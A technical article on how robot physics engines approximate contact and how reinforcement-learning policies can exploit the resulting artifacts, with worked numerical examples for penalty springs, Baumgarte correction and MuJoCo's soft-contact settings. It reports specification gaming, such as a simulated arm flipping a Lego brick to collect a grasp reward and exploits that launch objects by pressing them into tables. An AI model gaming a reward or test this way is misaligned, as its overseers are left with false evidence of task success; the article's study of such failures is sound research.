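# Contact-physics artifacts in robot simulators and the policies that exploit them

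## Simulated contact and policies trained on it

A robot simulator is a program that computes how a robot and the objects around it move under gravity, motor torques and contact. Engineers use simulators to check controllers before risking hardware, and researchers use them to train controllers by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that needs more trials than a physical robot could perform or withstand. Free motion, such as an arm swinging through the air, takes little computation. Contact is harder, and simulators only approximate the forces between touching bodies. The approximation can leave one solid part sunk inside another, create energy, or give a fingertip more grip than any real surface has. A contact artifact is behaviour of this kind that occurs in the simulation but not in the real system. A controller trained in simulation can earn reward from these artifacts and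 may come to depend on them.

A simulator's physics engine computes the mechanics. ODE (the Open Dynamics Engine) and Bullet were early open-source engines that became widely used. MuJoCo (Multi-Joint Dynamics with Contact) became a favourite of reinforcement-learning researchers, and DeepMind bought it in 2021 and made it free. PhysX comes from the chip maker NVIDIA, while RaiSim and Drake are newer engines written for robotics. In *Contact Models in Robotics*, Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the contact algorithms of several engines on one code base to compare them. They concluded that some common approximations can badly widen the gap between simulation and reality.

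### One step of simulated time

A physics engine advances simulated time in steps of length h, called the timestep. Le Lidec and colleagues use a timestep of one millisecond in most of their experiments. The engine repeats the same routine at every step.

Contact simulation begins with collision detection. The engine finds the pairs of shapes in the scene that touch or overlap. For each contact it computes a signed distance φ, which is positive for a gap, zero for touching and negative for an overlap. The depth of the overlap is called the penetration. The usual distance algorithm works only on convex shapes, so an object such as a mug or a bracket must be split into convex pieces before the simulation starts.

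Next come the contact forces. In a simple time-stepping engine they enter through this equation:

M v⁺ = M v + h (τ − b) + Jᵀ λ

Here v and v⁺ are the joint velocities before and after the step, M is the inertia matrix, τ is the vector of motor torques, and b combines gravity and the forces due to rotation. The unknown λ contains the contact impulses, which are forces multiplied by h, and the matrix Jᵀ converts these impulses at the contact points into their effect on the joints. Without the last term, the equation gives the velocity the robot would have if it could pass through everything. The contact solver, the algorithm that finds λ, has to correct that velocity.

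Finally, the engine moves each body by h times its new velocity and starts the routine again. *Simulation*, a chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, describes much the same order. One function call first computes the accelerations, with collisions and contact forces among the intermediate results, and a numerical integrator then advances the state by h.

The engine checks for collisions only at each update. A part that approaches a table at 2 metres per second covers 2 millimetres in a one-millisecond step, so it can be clear of the table at one update and well inside it at the next. A simulator could in principle stop at the exact instant of every impact, but most robot simulators do not. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, predicting all the collisions in a complex scene is intractable, and projecting the bodies back out of each other after every step takes too much computation. *IndustReal*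 (2023), a project on robotic assembly, likewise treats spurious overlaps as unavoidable in contact-rich simulation, especially at real-time speed. Every engine therefore needs a rule for bodies that already overlap, and many contact artifacts come from that rule.

### The rigid-contact ideal

The force at a contact point has two parts. The normal force acts at right angles to the surfaces and pushes the bodies apart. The tangential force, friction, acts along the surfaces.

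For perfectly rigid bodies, the normal part of λ, written λₙ, obeys three rules. The bodies never overlap (φ ≥ 0). The contact can push but never pull (λₙ ≥ 0). A force exists only while the bodies touch (φ · λₙ = 0, so at least one of the two is always zero). A cup resting on a table has no gap and a normal force equal to its weight. Once a hand lifts the cup, there is a gap and the table exerts no force on it. Mechanics textbooks call these three rules the Signorini condition. Engines usually apply it to velocities, as *Kamino* (2026), a simulator for graphics processors, does. At a closed contact, the bodies may then separate or the contact may push, but not both.

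Friction follows Coulomb's law. Its size can be at most μ times the normal force, where μ is the friction coefficient of the two surfaces:

‖λₜ‖ ≤ μ λₙ

With μ = 0.5, a block that presses on the floor with 10 newtons can resist a sideways pull of up to 5 newtons before it slips. All the permitted contact forces, drawn as arrows from the contact point, fill a cone around the normal direction called the friction cone, which is wider for larger μ. The surfaces cannot supply a force outside this cone. Once the contact slides, the maximum dissipation principle sets the friction force to its largest permitted size, directly opposite the direction of slip.

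The ideal contact laws are themselves a model. Real materials deform under pressure, and friction varies with sliding speed, as Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*. Le Lidec and colleagues concede that the laws are still hypotheses, but say they have held up in tests and are "arguably better than their relaxations".

### Why engines relax the ideal

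The ideal is hard to solve because each contact point can stick, slide or separate, and the equations differ for each case. Which case applies depends on the velocity at the contact, which depends on the force that the solver has yet to compute. Eight contact points, a modest number for a robot hand around a box, allow 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Practical solvers do not try every combination, but the problem is still neither convex nor smooth. According to the *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the standard formulation with friction is NP-hard, a worst-case result which means that no known method solves every instance quickly.

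The ideal of perfectly rigid contact may also allow more than one solution for the contact forces. A perfectly rigid four-legged table can distribute its weight among its legs in infinitely many ways, all of which keep it still. The same ambiguity arises in legged robots whenever they have too many contacts for their motion to determine the force at each one. Making each foot slightly compressible removes the ambiguity, because how far each foot compresses then determines how much load it carries.

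Smoothness matters to anyone who wants to optimise through the simulator. Under the ideal, the normal force is zero for any gap, however small, and can take any value at all when the gap closes. On a graph this is a vertical line, and a method that improves a controller by following slopes gets no useful slope from it. Engines tilt the line. The plainest way is penalty contact, in which a spring and a damper push overlapping bodies apart. *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches* (2021) has the usual formula:

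fₙ = max(0, −k φ − d vₙ)

The stiffness k multiplies the penetration, d multiplies the speed of approach, and the maximum with zero prevents the contact force from pulling the bodies together. MuJoCo instead treats non-overlap as a soft constraint, which the solver may violate for a penalty. In both designs, a loaded contact normally involves some penetration.

Speed is another reason for shortcuts. Training a controller can take billions of calls to the simulator, by Le Lidec and colleagues' estimate, so the time each step takes determines what is feasible. The MuJoCo documentation says that for optimisation "there is no such thing as fast-enough simulation". *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021) traces some shortcuts back to games and film, where a stable picture matters more than an accurate one. Some engines, for example, ignore gyroscopic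 forces or change velocities directly.

Physics engines depart from ideal contact physics in different ways. Many ODE and Bullet solvers replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, which makes friction depend on direction. MuJoCo and Drake keep the cone but allow a sliding contact to push on the bodies while they separate. RaiSim prevents this, but as a result its friction no longer points exactly opposite to the slip.

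Researchers disagree about whether softness is a defect. MuJoCo's developers argue that all materials deform and that designers often make the touching parts of robots soft on purpose, so a soft model can be more realistic. Le Lidec and colleagues reply that MuJoCo's default softness is a numerical trick, because it comes from a small multiple of a matrix in the solver rather than from any property of the material. These positions are compatible, because softness improves the model when it is measured on a real rubber fingertip, but only by luck when it is chosen to suit the solver. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on robot learning by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, similarly notes that calibrated softness may describe rubber better than a rigid model does, but that in a tight-fitting assembly soft contact can let a part slide into place where the real part would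 jam.

### Policies, rewards and parallel training

In reinforcement learning the controller is a policy, a function from the robot's observations to its actions, now usually a neural network. For example, in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy observed the angles and speeds of six arm joints and three finger joints, and the positions of the bricks. Each action was a set of nine joint velocities. Every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, the policy chose an action, the simulator advanced, and a reward function written by the researchers returned a number. Each attempt, called an episode, ended after 150 such rounds, or 7.5 seconds.

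The return is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Training starts from a policy that acts more or less at random and adjusts it over many episodes to increase its average return. The simulator's physics affects this objective only through the rewards that result from the physics.

Popov and colleagues ran up to 16 simulated robots in parallel, and in their best setting a reliable stacking policy needed a million rounds of experience, less than an hour of simulated time per robot. Present-day training is much larger, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe simulators that run thousands of robots at once on a graphics processor. One of them, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, runs both the physics and the learning on that processor. *Physical AI* cites speed-ups of a hundred to a thousand times over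 older pipelines, enough to train a four-legged robot to walk in minutes. At a one-millisecond timestep, simulating 4,000 robots for one minute takes 240 million physics steps, all with approximate contact.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance on a physical robot. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and use "reality gap" for the difference between the two environments. The sim-to-real gap can be small even when the simulator is wrong, because a policy may be robust to the errors.

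### Modelling errors, exploits and faulty rewards

A trained policy can disappoint its designers for reasons that look alike from outside and need different repairs.

A modelling error may make a policy fail on the real robot without having made the task easier in simulation. Suppose a robot learns to push a box to a mark on a table, and the simulated friction is slightly lower than the real friction. On the real table, the box stops short.

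An exploit is learned behaviour that earns more reward because of an artifact. For example, a policy rewarded for an object's height may learn to press the object into a table until the physics engine corrects the overlap by launching the object into the air. *Physical AI* lists exploitable artifacts including interpenetration, spurious impulses and contacts that stick when they should slide.

An agent can exploit a faulty reward even when the simulated physics is sound. Popov and colleagues found that their arm learned nothing when rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movement almost never produced one. They therefore gave rewards of 0.125 for reaching the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it. The grasp component counted the brick as held if it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that only a held brick could be that high. While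 designing these components, they at one point computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over and collected the reward without the intended grasp. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) later wrote that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. A real arm would have earned the same reward by flipping a real brick. The original paper mentions the flip in part of one sentence, alongside a similar fault in which the agent did not stack the bricks because letting go would have ended its grasping reward. With better components, the agents did learn to stack.

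An exploit differs from a modelling error in where the policy's reward comes from. A change in score after the physics is corrected does not settle the question, because the box-pushing policy will also score differently when the friction changes. Retrained on correct friction, the box pusher can reach its target as well as before, but the policy that earned its reward by launching the object must learn to lift it, if it can. One policy may exploit an error that merely affects another. If simulated friction is too high, a robot with an ordinary gait may occasionally slip on the real floor without having exploited the error, while another may have exploited it by learning to lean into turns at an angle that only the simulated floor would hold.

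Published usage is looser than this. Krakovna and colleagues group simulator bugs and faulty rewards together as specification gaming, because they treat the choice of training environment as part of specifying the task. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on force-based grasping with a robot hand, uses "reward hacking" to mean exploiting unreal physics, typically friction. *Physical AI* comes closer to the distinction made here. It separates a gap in the dynamics from a gap in the objective, such as a success test that accepts a plug at the right depth even though it would not hold in a real fixture, and assigns them different remedies. Better contact physics could stop a table from launching a brick, but it would not have stopped the Lego agent, whose reward needed a better reference point on the brick.

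## How contact springs can launch an object

A simulated table can throw a brick into the air even when the program has no bugs. An engine that follows its contact rule exactly can still send an object away faster than it arrived, because it evaluates the rule only once per timestep. The effect is clearest in penalty contact.

### The contact spring and its stability limit

For stiffness k, damping d, penetration p and closing speed c, the penalty force from the previous section is

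f = k p + d c

or zero if this comes out negative. According to Drumwright (2008), in *A fast and stable penalty method for rigid body simulation*, the usual implementation oscillates and allows considerable penetration.

A stiffer spring reduces the penetration. A 0.1 kg block weighs about 1 newton, so it sinks 1.1 mm into a surface with k = 900 N/m and only 0.011 mm into one with k = 90,000 N/m. Anyone who wants a solid-looking table will choose the larger value. But a stiff spring also oscillates fast. A mass m on a spring k swings at the natural frequency

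ω = √(k/m)

in radians per second, and the timestep has to be short enough to follow the swing.

The time-stepping scheme of the previous section, semi-implicit Euler, updates the velocity first and then moves the body with the new velocity. For an undamped block at height x above the surface (negative when it overlaps), one step on the spring is

v⁺ = v − h ω² x
x⁺ = x + h v⁺

Eliminating the velocity gives a relation between three successive heights:

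xₙ₊₁ − (2 − h²ω²) xₙ + xₙ₋₁ = 0

Solutions of the form xₙ = λⁿ must satisfy λ² − (2 − h²ω²) λ + 1 = 0. The two roots multiply to 1. If hω is below 2, both are complex numbers of size 1 and the oscillation stays bounded. If hω is above 2, both are real, one has a size greater than 1, and the oscillation grows at every step. The stability limit is therefore

h = 2/ω

The documentation of Newton, another physics engine, also warns that its semi-implicit solver needs a timestep small enough for the stiffness and damping in the scene, but it gives no formula. Dinev et al. (2018) note that at large fixed timesteps the oscillations can become so extreme that they look like explosions.

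The step-size limit can be easy to meet when the springs are fitted to real contacts. Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, tuned three simulators to 550 recorded tosses of a 0.37 kg acrylic cube onto a wooden table. The best stiffness for Drake was 10,800 N/m, which by the formula above allows steps of up to 11.7 ms. This figure only indicates the scale, because the formula assumes semi-implicit Euler and Drake's solver is more robust. The study used steps of about 0.7 ms and found that shorter ones did not improve any simulator's predictions.

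### A launch below the limit

The 0.1 kg block moves down at 1 m/s onto the stiff surface, with k = 90,000 N/m and no gravity or damping. The natural frequency is √900,000, or about 949 radians per second, and the stability limit is 2.11 ms, so a timestep of 2 ms is within the limit. For each millimetre of penetration at the start of a step, the spring pushes with 90 N for 2 ms and changes the block's velocity by 90 × 0.002 / 0.1 = 1.8 m/s.

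The outcome depends on the block's height when its last free step begins:

| Starting height | Step | Height at start of step | Force | New velocity | New height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the surface | 1 | 0 mm | 0 N | −1.0 m/s | −2.0 mm |
| At the surface | 2 | −2.0 mm | 180 N | +2.6 m/s | +3.2 mm |
| 1 mm above | 1 | +1.0 mm | 0 N | −1.0 m/s | −1.0 mm |
| 1 mm above | 2 | −1.0 mm | 90 N | +0.8 m/s | +0.6 mm |

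The block that starts at the surface leaves at 2.6 m/s, with 2.6² ≈ 6.8 times its original kinetic energy. The block that starts 1 mm higher leaves at 0.8 m/s and has lost about a third of its energy. To send either block back at its arrival speed, the surface would need to deliver an impulse of 0.2 newton-seconds. It delivers 0.36 to the first block and 0.18 to the second, because the simulator calculates the force once, at the start of the step, and applies it for the whole 2 ms.

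The engine makes two errors with the faster block. First, it applies no force during the first step, because the penetration was zero when the step began. The block therefore reaches a depth of 2 mm at full speed, where a real spring of this stiffness would have stopped it at 1.05 mm. Then the engine applies the force for a depth of 2 mm throughout the next step, although a block moving at 2.6 m/s clears the surface in less than 0.8 ms. The contact force alone raises the block's kinetic energy from 0.05 to 0.338 joules.

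The exit speed varies with the starting height. From 0.5 mm above the surface, the block leaves at 1.7 m/s. From 1.5 mm, it spends two steps in contact and leaves at 1.16 m/s. The lowest exit speed, 0.38 m/s, comes from a start at about 1.23 mm. The block loses energy from some heights, but averaged over all starting heights, it leaves with about 2.6 times the energy it had on arrival.

This may seem to contradict the description of the semi-implicit method in the documentation of Newton as one that preserves energy. For a spring, the quantity that the method preserves exactly is

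v² + ω²x² − h ω² x v

The first two terms are the true energy, up to a constant factor, and the third is a by-product of the finite timestep. The sum is 1 when the block reaches the surface and 6.76 + 9.22 − 14.98 = 1 after the launch. A contact spring can only push, so it releases the block at 3.2 mm, and the block keeps its 2.6 m/s. If the spring could also pull, the excess speed would disappear later in the oscillation. The stability limit keeps a lasting oscillation from growing, but it does not limit the block's speed when it leaves the contact.

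With a timestep of 0.2 ms, one millimetre of penetration changes the velocity by only 0.18 m/s per step. Starting at the surface, the block now needs 17 steps, of which these are a selection:

| Step | Height at start of step | Force | New velocity | New height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 mm | 0 N | −1.000 m/s | −0.200 mm |
| 2 | −0.200 mm | 18.0 N | −0.964 m/s | −0.393 mm |
| 3 | −0.393 mm | 35.4 N | −0.893 m/s | −0.571 mm |
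| 8 | −1.028 mm | 92.6 N | −0.146 m/s | −1.058 mm |
| 9 | −1.058 mm | 95.2 N | +0.045 m/s | −1.049 mm |
| 16 | −0.304 mm | 27.4 N | +0.985 m/s | −0.107 mm |
| 17 | −0.107 mm | 9.6 N | +1.005 m/s | +0.094 mm |

Energy increases by 0.9 percent. A block that starts 1 mm above the surface reaches it exactly after five free steps, then repeats the same sequence. From any other height, the final energy stays within about 1 percent of the original. This improvement requires ten times as many steps per second of simulated time.

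A controller can influence the block's height at the start of the last free step. At an approach speed of 1 m/s, changing the speed by 1 percent during the last tenth of a second shifts the block by 1 mm. At the 2 ms timestep, that shift is enough to change the exit speed from 0.8 to 2.6 m/s. If the simulation restarts from the same state, the same movement produces the same launch, so trial and error can find it without any information about the timestep. The gain can also compound, because the ratio of exit speed to arrival speed does not depend on the arrival speed. A block that returned at 2.6 m/s and again met the surface exactly at the start of a step would leave at 6.76 m/s.

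### Damping and implicit integration

More damping can make the launch worse. In continuous time, critical damping (about 190 newton-seconds per metre for this block and spring) would leave almost no rebound, with the block coming away at 0.14 m/s. At the 2 ms timestep, the block that starts at the surface is 2 mm deep and still closing at 1 m/s when the engine first computes a force. The spring contributes 180 N and the damper 190 N. The damper's force should fall as the block slows, but the engine holds the full 370 N constant until the next update, which throws the block out at 6.4 m/s.

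An implicit method avoids this by computing the force from the state at the end of the step, which the engine has to solve for. For the undamped spring, the velocity update becomes

v⁺ = (v − h ω² x) / (1 + h²ω²)

At the 2 ms timestep, the block that starts at the surface slows to 0.22 m/s in its first step, reverses in its second, and leaves at 0.12 m/s. It loses 98 percent of its energy even though the spring has no damper. According to Dinev and co-authors, most real-time simulators accept this numerical damping and use backward Euler, the basic implicit method, because the alternatives cannot guarantee plausible motion at large timesteps. NVIDIA's PhysX offers an implicit spring contact, and the *Rigid Body Dynamics* chapter of its documentation recommends it for contacts that easily become unstable.

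MuJoCo's developers also object that plain spring-damper contact calculates force only from position and velocity. It ignores the other forces on the body, so every step introduces an error that later steps must correct. MuJoCo's soft contacts take those forces into account.

### Velocity from the correction of overlap

Many engines have no contact spring and compute the contact impulses directly. DART's *Numerical Methods Primer* gives this as the reason DART often handles contact reasonably even with simple integrators. But bodies in these engines also end up overlapping, and the solver has to separate them.

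A rule that merely forbids further approach would leave an existing overlap in place for ever. *Contact and Friction Simulation for Computer Graphics*, a set of course notes, derives a stronger rule. If the signed distance is now φ and the bodies separate at speed vₙ, the distance after one step is approximately φ + h vₙ. For this to be at least zero, vₙ must be at least p/h. Engines commonly ask for a fraction β of that speed:

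vₙ ≥ β p / h

Baumgarte stabilisation tries to remove a fraction β of the overlap between objects in each time step. In a comparison of contact solvers, the game-physics project Box2D (2024) uses β = 0.2. Its developer considers the method crude, though it needs little computation, and says that it can create energy and jitter without careful tuning.

Suppose the 0.1 kg block is at rest, 5 mm inside a table, with a timestep of 2 ms and β = 0.2. The solver must give it an upward velocity of 0.2 × 0.005 / 0.002 = 0.5 m/s, which moves it up 1 mm in that step and leaves 4 mm of overlap. The required velocity is now only 0.4 m/s, but the contact can't slow the block down because it can only push. The block therefore keeps the momentum it gained from the overlap correction. Under normal gravity, it rises about 13 mm, to roughly 8 mm above the table.

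For a given overlap, a shorter timestep makes this launch faster. At the 60 steps per second typical of games, the same 5 mm overlap produces 0.06 m/s, and at a timestep of 1 ms it produces 1 m/s. But a shorter step also reduces the overlap that a fast approach can create. A body that arrives at speed c sinks in by at most h c before the engine detects it, so the correction speed is at most β c, or a fifth of the arrival speed when β = 0.2. A Baumgarte launch that gains energy therefore needs an overlap that the approach did not create.

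Objects that overlap at the start of a simulation can fly apart, which is why Box2D replaced the method in 2007. Pressure can also create overlap. In PhysX, a program can move a body along a prescribed path regardless of the forces on it, and NVIDIA cautions that such a body can squeeze an object deep into a wall. A simulated arm that holds its commanded position very stiffly could plausibly do much the same. A solver that stops too early may also leave overlaps. Acosta and colleagues explain that Bullet's solver may return an unfinished answer after a fixed number of iterations, and Bullet then relies on Baumgarte stabilisation to enforce the contact.

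### Caps and split impulses

A simple protection is to cap the corrective velocity. In the physics engine Rapier, the default cap is 3 m/s for a scene measured in metres. Rapier's *Integration parameters* explains that without a cap, the solver could resolve a deep penetration "explosively". PhysX also has a setting that limits the velocity the solver can introduce to correct penetrations, according to the PhysX header file on Code Browser. The robot-learning framework Isaac Lab exposes this setting in metres per second, according to its source code.

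The right cap is hard to choose. A body that kept a corrective velocity of 3 m/s would rise 46 cm, which is plenty for a policy rewarded for height. With a cap of 0.1 m/s, however, a 5 mm overlap takes 50 ms to clear, and a robot can press the object further in during that time. *Physics defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, a page in the Unity game engine's manual, warns that very large values can cause instability and that values that are too small may fail to separate the bodies. A cap on the correction term also has no effect on a plain penalty spring, which has no such term. PhysX can also limit the total impulse at a contact. The default limit is the largest number the program can store, and with a much lower one, a table could fail to stop a heavy object.

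Split-impulse methods aim to keep the correction from adding momentum by using the corrective velocity to move the bodies and then discarding it. According to NVIDIA, the PhysX solver first runs position iterations, which include the correction, and moves the bodies with the resulting velocities. It then runs velocity iterations, normally without the correction, and carries only their result into the next step. In the 5 mm example, the block would still move up by 1 mm in the first step, but it would begin the next step at rest if the velocity iterations converged. The block's velocity, as read from PhysX, may therefore not match its change in position.

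Box2D achieved the same separation in 2007 by correcting positions with pseudo-velocities kept separate from the real ones. A newer variant moves the bodies, then repeats the velocity calculation without the correction. Rapier does this once per solver iteration by default. Lifting a block out of a table still adds gravitational potential energy, which is 0.005 joules for the 0.1 kg block and a 5 mm overlap.

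The protection depends on the settings, because without velocity iterations, no later pass removes the correction from the velocities. PhysX runs one velocity iteration by default, but NVIDIA says that its newer solver often works well with none, unless the scene starts with significant geometric errors. A robot that can press objects into each other may create such errors long after the start.

### The rebound of a real spring

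An object can jump away from a surface without any simulator artifact. Pressing a block into a stiff rubber pad does work on the pad, which returns part of that work when the block is released. If the pad has a stiffness of 90,000 N/m, pressing a 0.1 kg block 2 mm deep takes 180 N and stores 0.18 joules. Without losses, the released block leaves at 1.9 m/s. A policy that uses this rebound relies on legitimate physics if the real surface is as stiff as the simulated one and loses as little energy.

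A simulated contact can return too much energy even when the simulator's arithmetic is sound. The acrylic cube used by Acosta and colleagues had an estimated restitution of 0.125, so it left the table at about an eighth of its arrival speed and kept less than 2 percent of the kinetic energy of its motion towards the table. A simulated surface that returned half of that incoming energy would not create any, but it would still be a bad model of this table.

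A single launch can contain both real and spurious energy. With a timestep of 2 ms, the block leaves the pad at 3.6 m/s with 0.648 J, of which the hand supplied 0.18 J and the time-stepping created 0.468 J. With a timestep of 0.2 ms, the exit speed falls to about 1.9 m/s. An energy account that includes the work of every motor and every other body will reveal such a surplus, whether in a simple scene like this one or in the recorded motion of a trained policy. Shortening the timestep is a quicker test, because the rebound of a genuine spring barely changes, while the speed of a Baumgarte launch from a fixed overlap increases in inverse proportion to the timestep.

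## MuJoCo's soft contacts and their settings

Every contact in MuJoCo has a spring and a damper. Together they set a target acceleration, and an optimisation over all the contacts then finds the forces. In a penalty simulator, like the one that launched the block, the spring and damper produce the force directly. This difference affects how deep a pressed object sinks and how fast it comes back out.

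### From target acceleration to force

Let r be the signed distance at a contact, negative when the bodies overlap, and v the speed at which they separate. MuJoCo computes a reference acceleration:

a_ref = −b v − k r

Since a_ref is an acceleration, the stiffness k is in 1/s² and the damping b is in 1/s. A stiffness of 2,500 therefore means 2,500 per second squared, not 2,500 newtons per metre.

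The engine also computes a_u, the acceleration that the bodies would have at the contact point without any contact force. Gravity and the motors both enter into it. The acceleration that results from the contact, a_c, lies between the two:

a_c = d a_ref + (1 − d) a_u

MuJoCo calls the weight d the impedance. It lies between 0 and 1, and a contact with d close to 1 almost enforces the reference acceleration. For a single body of mass m touching at one point, the rule amounts to a force of

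f = m d (a_ref − a_u)

or zero if this comes out negative. The load on the body is inside the formula, through a_u. If a robot presses harder, the contact force rises in the same timestep, before the penetration has changed at all.

With several contacts, each force also changes the acceleration at the others, so the solver finds all of them together. It looks for the forces f that minimise

½ fᵀ (A + R) f + fᵀ (a_u − a_ref)

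while staying inside their friction cones. The matrix A contains the acceleration that a unit force at one contact causes at each of the contacts. R is a diagonal matrix that makes the contacts soft, and its entries follow from the impedance:

Rᵢ = Âᵢ (1 − dᵢ) / dᵢ

Here Âᵢ is an estimate of the i-th diagonal entry of A. The problem is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a false minimum. Because every entry of R is positive, the problem has exactly one solution, so even the four-legged table from the first section gets a definite load on each leg. MuJoCo does not permit setting R to zero, which would make the contacts rigid. MuJoCo's developers compare the reference acceleration to Baumgarte stabilisation, except that it changes the optimisation problem rather than adding a force.

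### The two settings

Users set b, k and d indirectly, through two attributes, solref and solimp. MuJoCo's *Modeling* lists the defaults as "0.02 1" for solref and "0.9 0.95 0.001 0.5 2" for solimp.

The solimp numbers describe how the impedance varies with penetration. By default, it is 0.9 at the surface and rises to 0.95 at a depth of 0.001 metres. The last two numbers shape the curve in between. The *MuJoCo Solver Guide* from robolaweb wrongly presents the first two numbers as error thresholds and says the engine applies no force below the lower one. Both numbers are impedances, and a default contact is already near full strength at the surface.

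In solref, the first number is a time constant in seconds and the second a damping ratio. The engine converts them with

b = 2 / (d_w · timeconst)

k = d(r) / (d_w² · timeconst² · dampratio²)

where d_w is the impedance at full depth. If the impedance is constant, the products that govern the motion are simpler:

d b = 2 / timeconst

d k = 1 / (timeconst² · dampratio²)

With MuJoCo's default settings, the damping is 100 per second and the stiffness is 2,500 per second squared, so the contact behaves like a critically damped spring with a natural frequency of 50 radians per second.

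Because the damping ratio appears only in the formula for k, lowering dampratio from 1 to 0.1 leaves the damping unchanged and makes the spring a hundred times stiffer. To remove the damping, a user needs the direct format, which specifies stiffness and damping as negative numbers. For example, "-2500 0" keeps the default stiffness and sets the damping to zero. MuJoCo's developers recommend this format for fitting a contact to measurements.

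The solver may also use different contact settings from the ones the user entered. When two touching objects have different solref values, MuJoCo normally averages them. But if either object uses the direct format, MuJoCo takes the smaller value for each of the two numbers. A cube with "-2500 0" on a table with "0.02 1" therefore gets "-2500 0", an undamped contact. The physics engine Newton, which can run MuJoCo as one of its solvers, can instead add damping that the user didn't want. According to Newton's *MuJoCo Integration*, a shape whose stiffness or damping is zero gets MuJoCo's default contact, so someone who sets the damping to zero to make an object bouncy gets a critically damped one.

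### How deep a pressed cube sinks

At rest, a_c and v are both zero, and the equation for a_c reduces to

d k r = (1 − d) a_u

Putting in the expression for d k gives the resting depth:

r = a_u (1 − d) · timeconst² · dampratio²

Suppose a 50 g cube rests on a single contact, with d fixed at 0.95 and solref at "0.02 1". Under gravity alone, a_u is −9.81 m/s² and the cube sinks 0.2 mm. If something presses down on it with 20 N, a_u becomes −(20/0.05 + 9.81), or about −410 m/s², and the cube sinks 8.2 mm, which would be very visible on a Lego-sized brick.

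The formula's figures need some adjustment for a real model. With the default impedance curve, which is weaker near the surface, the resting cube sinks nearly 0.4 mm instead of 0.2 mm. The pressed cube sinks well past the first millimetre, so its figure barely changes. A cube lying flat usually touches at four points, which share the load and reduce the depth to roughly a quarter.

The depth under gravity doesn't depend on mass, so a 5 kg cube also sinks 0.2 mm, because R scales with the inverse of the mass. But a given pressing force pushes a lighter object deeper. With 20 N on it, the 5 kg cube would be only about 0.3 mm deep. Light objects that a strong robot can squeeze are therefore most at risk of deep penetration, and they include many of the objects a simulated hand picks up.

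A contact can also act before the surfaces meet. MuJoCo's margin setting inflates a shape by a given distance, and contact forces begin at the inflated surface. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), forces began at the margin minus a second setting, called gap, until version 3.9.0 in May. An old model file with both set to 0.1 metres therefore used to produce forces only on overlap, but unless someone converts it, it now produces them from 0.1 metres away.

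### Sudden release

The pressed cube matters for exploitation because the load can suddenly be removed. Suppose the 20 N load is removed while the cube is 8.2 mm deep. The speeds below are calculated from the published formulas for a single contact in continuous time, not measured in MuJoCo.

Ignoring gravity, a_u is zero after the release. The cube then moves according to

a_c = −d b v − d k r

starting at rest from r = −p, with p = 8.2 mm. Write ω for the square root of d k, here 50 radians per second. Without damping, the cube oscillates about the surface and reaches it at its highest speed:

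v = p ω = 0.0082 × 50 ≈ 0.41 m/s

With critical damping, the speed is

v(t) = p ω² t e^(−ωt)

It peaks at t = 1/ω, 20 milliseconds after the release, at

v = p ω / e ≈ 0.15 m/s

The contact stops pushing while the cube is still 6 mm deep. Past that point the damper would slow the cube, but the contact can't pull, so the force stays at zero and the cube drifts out at 0.15 m/s.

An ordinary spring that allowed the same depth under the same load would be much more dangerous. Its stiffness would be 2,500 N/m:

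| Contact | Force just before release | Force just after | Exit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, "0.02 1" | 20.5 N | 1.0 N | 0.15 m/s |
| MuJoCo, "-2500 0" | 20.5 N | 1.0 N | 0.41 m/s |
| Plain spring, no damper | 20.5 N | 20.5 N | 1.83 m/s |

In MuJoCo, most of the contact force is a response to the load and disappears when the load is removed. The remaining 1 N comes from the penetration. Even without a damper, the contact returns only 5 percent (1 − d) of the work that slow pressing would put into it.

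Gravity makes the default contact even safer. When a cube overlaps a table, the contact pushes it up until it settles at its resting depth. The cube never slows by more than about 2.7 m/s² as it rises. Gravity alone would slow it at 9.81 m/s², so the contact must keep supporting it, and the cube never leaves the table. Gravity doesn't pull a cube toward a wall, so a cube squeezed against one would drift away at about 0.15 m/s. Even with gravity, the undamped contact throws the cube about 8 mm off the table.

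Combining the two formulas shows which settings matter. For a given pressing force F on a mass m, the exit speed at critical damping is approximately

v = (F/m) (1 − d) · timeconst / e

Without damping, there is no division by e. Low impedance, a long time constant and a light object all make the launch faster. At an impedance of 0.5, the pressed cube would sink 82 mm and come out at 1.5 m/s even with critical damping. A stiffer contact makes the launch slower because the cube sinks less.

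A stiffer contact ejects objects faster when the depth is given instead of the force, as when a scene starts with objects already overlapping. From a depth of 5 mm, the default contact ejects an object at 0.09 m/s, and one with a time constant of 5 ms ejects it at 0.37 m/s. Removing the damping would multiply either speed by e, or about 2.7. MuJoCo's default contact is thus unlikely to launch objects at high speed as long as the timestep is short enough. The settings to look for in a model file are zero damping in the direct format and low impedance on light objects.

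### The two-timestep rule

MuJoCo's standard integrators compute a_ref from the position and velocity at the start of the step, so the errors described in the previous section can return if the contact is too fast for the timestep h. The recommended minimum for timeconst is 2h, which the refsafe flag enforces by default.

The formulas show what the rule prevents. Suppose a body just touches a surface at the start of a step and moves into it at speed c. It is c h deep before the engine first applies a force. With critical damping and constant impedance, one step then gives it a new velocity of

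v⁺ = c (2h/timeconst − 1) + c (h/timeconst)²

At timeconst = 2h, the body leaves at a quarter of its arrival speed. At timeconst = h, it leaves at twice its arrival speed, and at timeconst = h/2, seven times. The contact starts to create energy when timeconst falls below about 1.4h, so the rule includes some margin.

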